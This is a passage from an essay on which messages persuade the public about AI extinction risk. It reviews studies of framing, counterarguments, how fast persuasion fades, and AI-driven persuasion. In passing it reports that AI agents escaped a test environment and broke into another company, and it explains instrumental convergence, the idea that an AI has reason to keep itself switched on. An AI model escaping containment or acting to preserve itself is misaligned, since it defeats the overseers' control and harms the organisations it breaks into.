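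Kalla and Broockman later tested which parts of such a conversation change attitudes. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), canvassers talked to some voters about unauthorised immigrants using arguments alone. With other voters, they had the same conversation but added a non-judgmental exchange of stories. The arguments alone had no effect. Conversations with the stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, which is reliable but small for a method that needs a trained volunteer on every doorstep.

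Further experiments tested the different kinds of story separately and found the best support for letting voters hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question. If hearing about those experiences is what persuades voters, they may not need to tell their own stories, even though that seems to be the step that starts from the audience's beliefs. The campaigner still has to be willing to listen, but persuasion may depend more on what she tells the voter.

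Feinberg and Willer's 2019 review describes a field experiment that combined listening with moral reframing. Canvassers first found out which moral values a resident held, and pro-choice appeals that used one of those values were persuasive. Learning the resident's values first avoids the problem in Reinero and colleagues' experiments, where assuming the wrong value backfired.

The method is harder to apply to extinction, because no one would survive to tell the story. An engineer could describe watching an AI system get around a restriction, or a former employee could explain why she left her company. But these stories are about the people giving the warning. Hearing about an engineer's worry may not affect listeners the way meeting a member of a group they dislike does, since most people have no prejudice against engineers.

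### Answering the reasons a person gives

Facts were more persuasive in experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group who chatted with the model about something else.

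Someone who thinks the American government planned the September 11 attacks might argue that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. A general lecture on conspiracy theories wouldn't address that point, but the model could explain that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts. A human expert could do the same, but she would need to know about steel and about whatever the next person brought up.

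In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the researchers changed the model's instructions to find out why it worked. When they told it to persuade people without facts or evidence, the effect almost disappeared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested language models with nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Telling a model about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, but getting it to pack its answers with information made it much more so. The most persuasive models also made more false claims, so a message full of factual claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true.

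Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that a campaigner should spend more time learning the subject than studying the audience. But knowing someone's age or politics isn't the same as knowing their reasons, so the result doesn't show that answering those reasons is useless.

Kalla and Broockman found that arguments alone had no effect, while Costello and colleagues found that evidence accounted for almost all of the effect they measured. The difference may be due to what the researchers were trying to change. Dislike of a group is partly a feeling, and facts about immigration may not change it. But the beliefs that the Moon landings were faked and that a programmer can always switch an AI off are both claims about the world. Evidence should therefore help with objections to AI risk, even if stories do more to make people care about it.

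A campaigner shouldn't expect an effect of 20%, however, because the model was defending well-established facts against false theories. Nobody can show as firmly that AI will cause extinction, and an honest speaker who answers every objection will still have to admit that experts disagree.

### Why some Americans rejected the CAIS statement

To answer people's objections, a speaker has to know what they are. The best published evidence on objections to the CAIS statement is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), which analysed the reasons 342 Americans gave for disagreeing. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

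The table gives the main reasons and, for each, an invented reply that starts from it. Some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | A reply that starts there |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "You don't have to put AI above climate change. A government can cut emissions and also make AI companies test their systems." |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | "Maybe some people would survive. Would you still let a company release something it couldn't shut down?" |
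| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | "I'm not worried about the chatbot on your phone either. But companies are trying to build something much more powerful, and a treaty takes years to negotiate." |
| AI will stay under our control | 9% | "Programmers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of a test and broke into another company." |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | "Then let's keep the AI that finds new medicines. I want rules for the systems nobody can control." |
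| AI isn't intelligent or conscious enough | 5% | "A chess program feels nothing, and it still beats you." |

Many of those who mentioned other priorities were objecting to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale as world crises. Some might have agreed with a sentence that left the comparison out. But the comparison helps people understand that the signatories are talking about mass death and not about lost jobs. Rethink Priorities suggested an experiment to test whether the comparison does more good than harm.

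The complaint about priorities takes a different form in the press than among respondents. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, said AI's current problems deserved full attention. Respondents were more likely to name climate change, war or disease. A speaker can answer Clegg with evidence that concern about extinction doesn't crowd out concern about biased software, but this won't answer someone who is worried about the climate. Among younger respondents, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older ones.

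People who rejected the claim about extinction often accepted that AI was dangerous in other ways. One was more worried about governments using it against their own citizens. Social judgment theory suggests using a milder claim with this group, as the reply in the table does. To be candid, a speaker who fears extinction must still say so at some point.

Many respondents seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction now, nobody needed to worry about it now. One said Siri couldn't even take down his text messages reliably. A speaker could argue at length about when dangerous AI will arrive without addressing the missing step, that governments need to prepare before it does. People already accept this about flood defences, so an analogy might help if the speaker explains the connection.

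On control, several people wrote that AI only does what humans program it to do. For them, the most useful content is probably a sentence or two on how developers train AI, with a real example of an AI doing something its developers didn't want. Saying more about how terrible extinction would be doesn't answer their objection.

These replies might not change anyone's mind. Rethink Priorities warns that people may have come up with their reasons after deciding that they disagreed. Someone who dislikes the statement because it sounds hysterical might say that climate change matters more, then find another reason once a speaker has answered that one. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring belief before and after the conversation.

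The respondents also came from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight their answers to represent the country. More importantly, the percentages are out of date, because the respondents answered when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Later events have probably weakened "not yet" more than any other reason, since AI agents have now broken out of a test environment. But someone who used to say that AI was too primitive may now say that it is too useful to stop, and a campaigner would have to ask again to find out.

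### What AI researchers find convincing

AI researchers already know how developers train a model, so they need different replies than the public does. They also have more at stake, because a warning about AI is partly a criticism of their work.

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a 2022 pilot study in which about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers, and their favourite was a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in the field. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. They commonly complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, emphasised fear or existential risk too much, and lacked empirical evidence.

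The ratings measured how much people liked each piece, agreed with it and learned from it, but they don't show which piece changed anyone's view of the danger. A commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were also less forthright about existential risk. Steinhardt may have scored well partly because he asked readers to accept less than Carlsmith did. His technical style and his being a fellow researcher could also have helped, and the pilot can't separate these explanations. Everyone also went through the material in a specified order, so tiredness or an early good impression may have affected the later scores.

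Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Many didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to pursue certain other things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew little about it, 41% thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

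Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, in which case explaining the ideas could reduce scepticism. But the survey doesn't establish that unfamiliarity is the cause, for three reasons.

- The influence could run the other way. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about safety, and people who think the worry is silly don't.
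- A few safety researchers could produce much of the link. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a fellowship that Field also attended. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. They also knew the terms better than anyone else.
- The link is weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Plenty of well-informed people must be sceptics.

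Field also tested explanation directly by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages and asking for their views before and after. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, from the magazine *Wired*, was about AI but didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise it more than the *Wired* article did.

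Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages were also brief, and reading one is very different from learning a subject. The newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk changed their views more than the experts did, but they had chosen to attend and had an hour there.

Some participants explained why they resisted what they read. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to do that. To answer this objection, a speaker would have to explain why she expects the trend to continue, or make a case for caution that doesn't depend on it. Defining instrumental convergence or telling a more frightening story wouldn't address it.

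## Do framing effects survive counterarguments and time?

The participant in Field's survey who complained about a naive graph came up with that objection without prompting. In a political campaign, AI companies and their allies would supply objections to everyone, and weeks might pass between a message and a vote. In most experiments on AI messages, people read only one side of the case and answer questions a few minutes later, so the results probably overstate how well both direct and indirect messages work.

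### When the other side answers

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about a proposal to limit a city's growth. They chose a strong and a weak argument for each side, based on how other people had rated the strength of various arguments. The strong argument for the limits was that they would preserve open space, and the weak one was that they would build a sense of community. The strong argument against the limits was their economic cost, and the weak one was that voters weren't competent to decide the issue. Different groups read different combinations of these arguments, and a control group read none.

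| What people read | What happened to their opinions |
|---|---|
| A strong argument on one side | Moved towards that side |
| Strong arguments on both sides | The two roughly cancelled out |
| A strong argument against a weak one | Moved towards the strong one, and the weak one sometimes backfired |
| The same argument more than once | Repetition mattered much less than strength |

A second experiment, on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, had similar results. Framing still influenced people when they heard both sides, but a weak argument had little effect however often people heard it.

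A message about AI that does well by itself may therefore do badly once someone answers it. Critics can reply that a warning of extinction is science fiction, or answer a warning about jobs by saying that earlier machines created more work than they destroyed. Chong and Druckman's results don't show which warning would hold up better, but they suggest testing each against the best reply the industry is likely to make. Engagious played its focus groups a techno-optimist script, which did poorly, but focus groups can't measure how much of a warning's effect such a script cancels.

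The closest thing to a competitive test with AI is a balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' survey that mentioned both new jobs and lost ones. It still had more than half the pessimistic statement's effect on support for government intervention. Nobody has published the same test for extinction risk. Hoes and Gilardi didn't show anyone both headlines about existential risk and headlines about AI's benefits.

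*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested whether the effect of a message about the scientific consensus on climate change survives a counterargument. Among 2,167 people, the message raised estimates of how many experts agree by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people also read a claim that no consensus exists, and that claim alone lowered estimates by 9 points. Warning people beforehand that some groups spread misinformation for political reasons preserved some of the gain.

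Direct messages about AI often rely on the same kind of appeal, as the CAIS statement does with its list of signatories. An opponent can answer by naming a few eminent researchers who disagree. A campaigner could warn the audience to expect this, but she would have to do it differently from the climate researchers. Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so it would be unfair to call the sceptics' views misinformation. She can honestly tell people which objections they are likely to hear and what she thinks of them.

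Raising objections in this way seems to have little effect on how persuasive a message is. O'Keefe and Hoeken combined 107 comparisons of messages that mentioned the other side with messages that didn't, and found an average correlation with persuasion of practically zero (−0.002). An earlier review by O'Keefe suggests that this average combines two opposite effects. Messages that answered the objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive.

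### When the reply comes later

Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) added gaps between the messages. One experiment was about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, and the other was again about urban growth. When people read opposing arguments together, the arguments cancelled out, as before. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the one they read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

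In their second experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to judge each argument as they read it and gave others a task that didn't involve forming an opinion. Those who had judged the first argument were an exception, as they tended to keep their opinion after reading the opposing one.

This gives the industry an advantage over a campaigner who makes her case early and then runs out of money, because a company can wait until the week before a vote and spend heavily on the reply. It also gives the campaigner a reason to prefer a conversation or a public meeting, where people have to decide what they think, to an advert they half watch. In Broockman and Kalla's study of doorstep conversations about transgender people, the reduction in prejudice lasted at least three months, and support for an anti-discrimination law remained higher even after voters heard arguments against it.

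Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, studied the effects of time and counterarguments together. They randomly varied what Americans read about climate change over four waves of a survey, with 2,898 people completing the last. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate. In GW Today's *Study*, an article from his university, Porter called these gains "fleeting" and said that sceptical articles all but eliminated them. Newspapers also run warnings about AI alongside opinion columns dismissing them, so this study is probably a better guide to the effect of news coverage than an experiment with five headlines and no counterarguments.

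### How fast does persuasion fade?

Several research teams have contacted people again after persuading them. Alexander Coppock and colleagues had Americans read long newspaper opinion pieces, and *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* reports their result after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues did the same with British adults who had talked with GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 2,782 people questioned again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who had read either one or three messages about climate change.

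| What people read or did | Time since | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One climate message | 1 week | 32% |
| Three climate messages | 1 week | 83% |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | Up to 1 month | About 50% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with an AI persuader | 5–10 months | 14% |

Reading three climate messages persuaded people no more than reading one did, but the effect faded more slowly. After eight weeks that advantage was gone, and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded.

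The effects of election adverts fade even faster. In the 2000 US presidential campaign, half of an advert's effect disappeared within about four days, though a little remained after six weeks. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, let political scientists choose at random when and where to start its television adverts. The adverts had a large effect on voters' preferences, but most of that effect disappeared within about a week.

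Some effects last longer. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a Fox News article against legalising marijuana had about the same estimated effect a week later as on the day people read it, though the effect was small and could have been chance. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no decline over two months in the effect of their conversations about conspiracy theories. Occasionally a message becomes more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. This can happen when people find the arguments strong but discount them because of who made them, then remember the arguments better than the source. A good argument about AI from an unknown campaigner might benefit from this, but nobody has tested it.

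In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) expected a message to have a fleeting effect if it only reminded people of a consideration they already had, and a lasting effect if it gave them new information or showed them that a consideration applied where they hadn't thought it did. This distinction bears on the choice between direct and indirect framing.

If Coppock is right, the effect of a substitute message about jobs may fade quickly among people who already worry about jobs, because the message only reminds them. Consistent with this, Battiston and colleagues' statements had no detectable effect on support for intervention after two months. People could learn more from a direct message in 2023, when few had thought about extinction from AI. By late 2026 most Americans had heard that warning, so repeating it may also work only as a reminder. An explanation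 of how developers train AI, and why they can't choose what it ends up wanting, would still be new to many people. Coppock's theory predicts that the effect of this explanation would last longer than the effect of either warning. Researchers could test this by surveying people again after a month.

Without such a test, campaigners should discount the immediate results considerably. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk raised belief by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. If that effect faded by the same proportion as Hackenburg and colleagues' did, about 0.11 points would remain after a month, the equivalent of one reader in nine moving up one point.

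### How much does the choice of message matter?

Two large reviews suggest that the gap in effectiveness between messages is usually small and hard to predict. People who argue over framing assume that the gap is large.

O'Keefe and Hoeken covered 1,149 studies with about 280,000 participants. For 28 of the 30 message design choices they examined, the range of effects expected in a new study included zero, so a persuader who made the recommended choice could still end up with the less persuasive message. Specifying the audience or the type of message hardly helped. Even when they took two such conditions into account at once, 99% of the ranges included zero.

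These are the choices most relevant to a warning about AI, with two others for comparison:

| Choice | Average correlation | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the threat sound more severe | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Makes people seem more vulnerable to it | 0.16 | −0.25 to 0.52 |
| Says more strongly that the remedy works | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Tells people they are free to refuse | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
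| Gives more evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Only two choices have a reliable advantage. One is giving more evidence, and the other is a sales trick in which the seller confuses the customer, for instance by quoting a price in pennies, and then calls it a bargain. Someone warning about AI should therefore add evidence, whichever framing she prefers. The finding on telling people they are free to refuse also supports Soares's advice to tell a senator that he need not agree, though that finding comes from research on requests, not beliefs.

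O'Keefe and Hoeken mostly compared two ways of making the same case, and none of the 30 choices was between naming a catastrophe and talking about something else. Direct and substitute messages make different cases, which could have larger effects and lead people to support different laws. The small figures also don't mean that persuasion fails, because, as O'Keefe and Hoeken point out, two excellent messages can differ very little in their effects.

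The second review, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), used tests that campaigns ran for their own purposes. Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments on 617 adverts by 51 American campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 participants in total. They had every experiment that one testing company ran for these campaigns, so journals' preference for clear results did not skew the sample.

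Some adverts were slightly more persuasive than others, a difference that would be useful to a campaign with a large budget. If one advert persuades 2 viewers in 100 and another persuades 3, the second persuades 10,000 more people in an audience of a million, or 50% more for the same money. But popular theories about what makes an advert persuasive were little help in picking the better one, and what worked in one context didn't always work in another.

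In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,500 people who work in politics to guess how messages had performed in experiments. Their guesses were barely better than chance. Both sides of the dispute over AI rely partly on such guesses, which deserve little weight against a measured effect. Soares thinks most advocates underestimate plain speech, and Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents had to guess which message would make them act.

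People who seem unreachable can also be open to persuasion. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* compares climate sceptics' predicted and actual responses to newspaper articles. In its experiment, 935 sceptics read either one of 60 articles on climate change or a control article. Reading about climate change raised their sense of its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that also included policy support, action and donations rose by only 0.07, so again belief was easier to change than policy support or behaviour.

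### Eleven arguments and a song

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a survey that combines several of these problems. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four rounds with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. The researchers call the survey small and scrappy. They began it mainly out of curiosity and did no careful analysis or error checking.

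Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again. In some rounds, a list of counterarguments followed each argument.

| | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Left it the same |
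|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments | 7 people | 21 people | 12 people |
| Without them, main round | 20% | 15% | 65% |

When the survey included counterarguments, three times as many people became less worried as became more worried. If those who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur in only about one in 80 surveys. The fall in worry was therefore probably real, but the counterarguments may not have caused it, because AI Impacts removed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to read them, and the rounds differed in other ways.

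In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments, much less than in Georgiadis's study or at Soares's talk. About 100 of the 500 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, but even this difference is uncertain, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

The result is a reason for caution about direct framing, since all the arguments named the catastrophe and their effect may have reversed when people also read counterarguments. It doesn't favour indirect framing, because nobody read a message about jobs with counterarguments. The counterarguments also had no replies. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each, which O'Keefe's research on two-sided messages would support.

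One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it came third from last at raising their estimates. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but their ratings were still a poor guide to what changed their minds. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. This is a problem for any test that asks people which message is most compelling, including the MaxDiff test in which extinction came last.

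The answer format mattered about as much as the arguments. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they had trouble setting it to the same position twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem reasonable. Studies that use different formats can therefore get different results for how worried the same public is.

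The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. One was that people who agree about the world today might, with enough power, create futures that others would find catastrophic. The others were that AI would give people terrible new tools and that events would move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about powerful new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. The argument from expert opinion ranked last.

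The order of the arguments fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. It suggests that a speaker could name the catastrophe and still start with something familiar, by describing reckless people before hostile machines. But with only about 45 people per argument, a few unusual answers could change the order, so this idea needs testing in a larger experiment.

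The appeal to expert opinion may have failed because it cited a low number. It said that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, for example 5%, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Many participants therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were, and could reasonably have lowered their estimates. An appeal to experts who give higher figures, or one with no figure, as in the CAIS statement, might work better.

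### What moved opinion in 2026?

Campaigners can also look at changes in the polls, but these are particularly hard to interpret in 2026 because blunt warnings from people who build AI, resignations, the break-in at Hugging Face and election adverts about AI all reached the public within months of one another. If more Americans now think AI might destroy humanity, advocates of direct framing can credit the warnings, advocates of indirect framing can credit the adverts about jobs, and people who think framing hardly matters can credit the incidents.

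These causes also affected one another. An incident can lead a researcher to resign, the resignation can prompt a journalist to write about extinction, and a campaign then chooses adverts to suit the news. People who watched an interview with a worried engineer may already have been worried, so comparing them with people who didn't watch it wouldn't isolate the interview's effect. Effects also fade, so a warning in August that changed many minds might have left little trace in an October poll, while a weak advert from the day before could still show up.

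The same events will make new experiments harder to interpret. Even the control group has now heard the warnings, so a direct message has less to add. If such a message has no effect in a 2027 experiment, it might be because direct framing doesn't work, or because earlier warnings had already persuaded the participants.

A better experiment would assign people at random to one of six groups:

1. no message;
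2. extinction only;
3. jobs only;
4. jobs, then extinction;
5. extinction, then jobs;
6. the Hugging Face incident only, told to people who hadn't heard of it.

The messages would be equally long and concrete, and would all end with the same proposed law. A week later, half of each group would read the best reply an AI company could write to the message they had seen. Everyone would answer the same questions before reading, immediately afterwards, and one and three months later. The questions would cover the chance of extinction, loss of control, the proposed law and the priority people give to AI, and end with a real petition.

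Few organisations could afford this. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the difference is 2 points and they need about 9,800 per group. Many people also drop out. Jeong and colleagues kept 61% of their participants over two weeks in one experiment, and 38% and 54% over one week in two others. If 60% came back, a study with six groups would need to start with nearly 100,000 people. The questions asked beforehand could reduce that by more than half, provided people's first answers predict their later ones well.

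That would still be a study of people paid to read. To measure the effects of real campaigns, an organisation that already planned to advertise could randomly assign its adverts among the roughly 210 American television markets, as Perry's campaign did in part of Texas. Some markets would get adverts about extinction, some would get adverts about jobs, and the rest would get none until later. All the markets would receive the same national news, so a new incident or resignation would affect each group about equally. If opinion then differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the adverts would be the likely cause.
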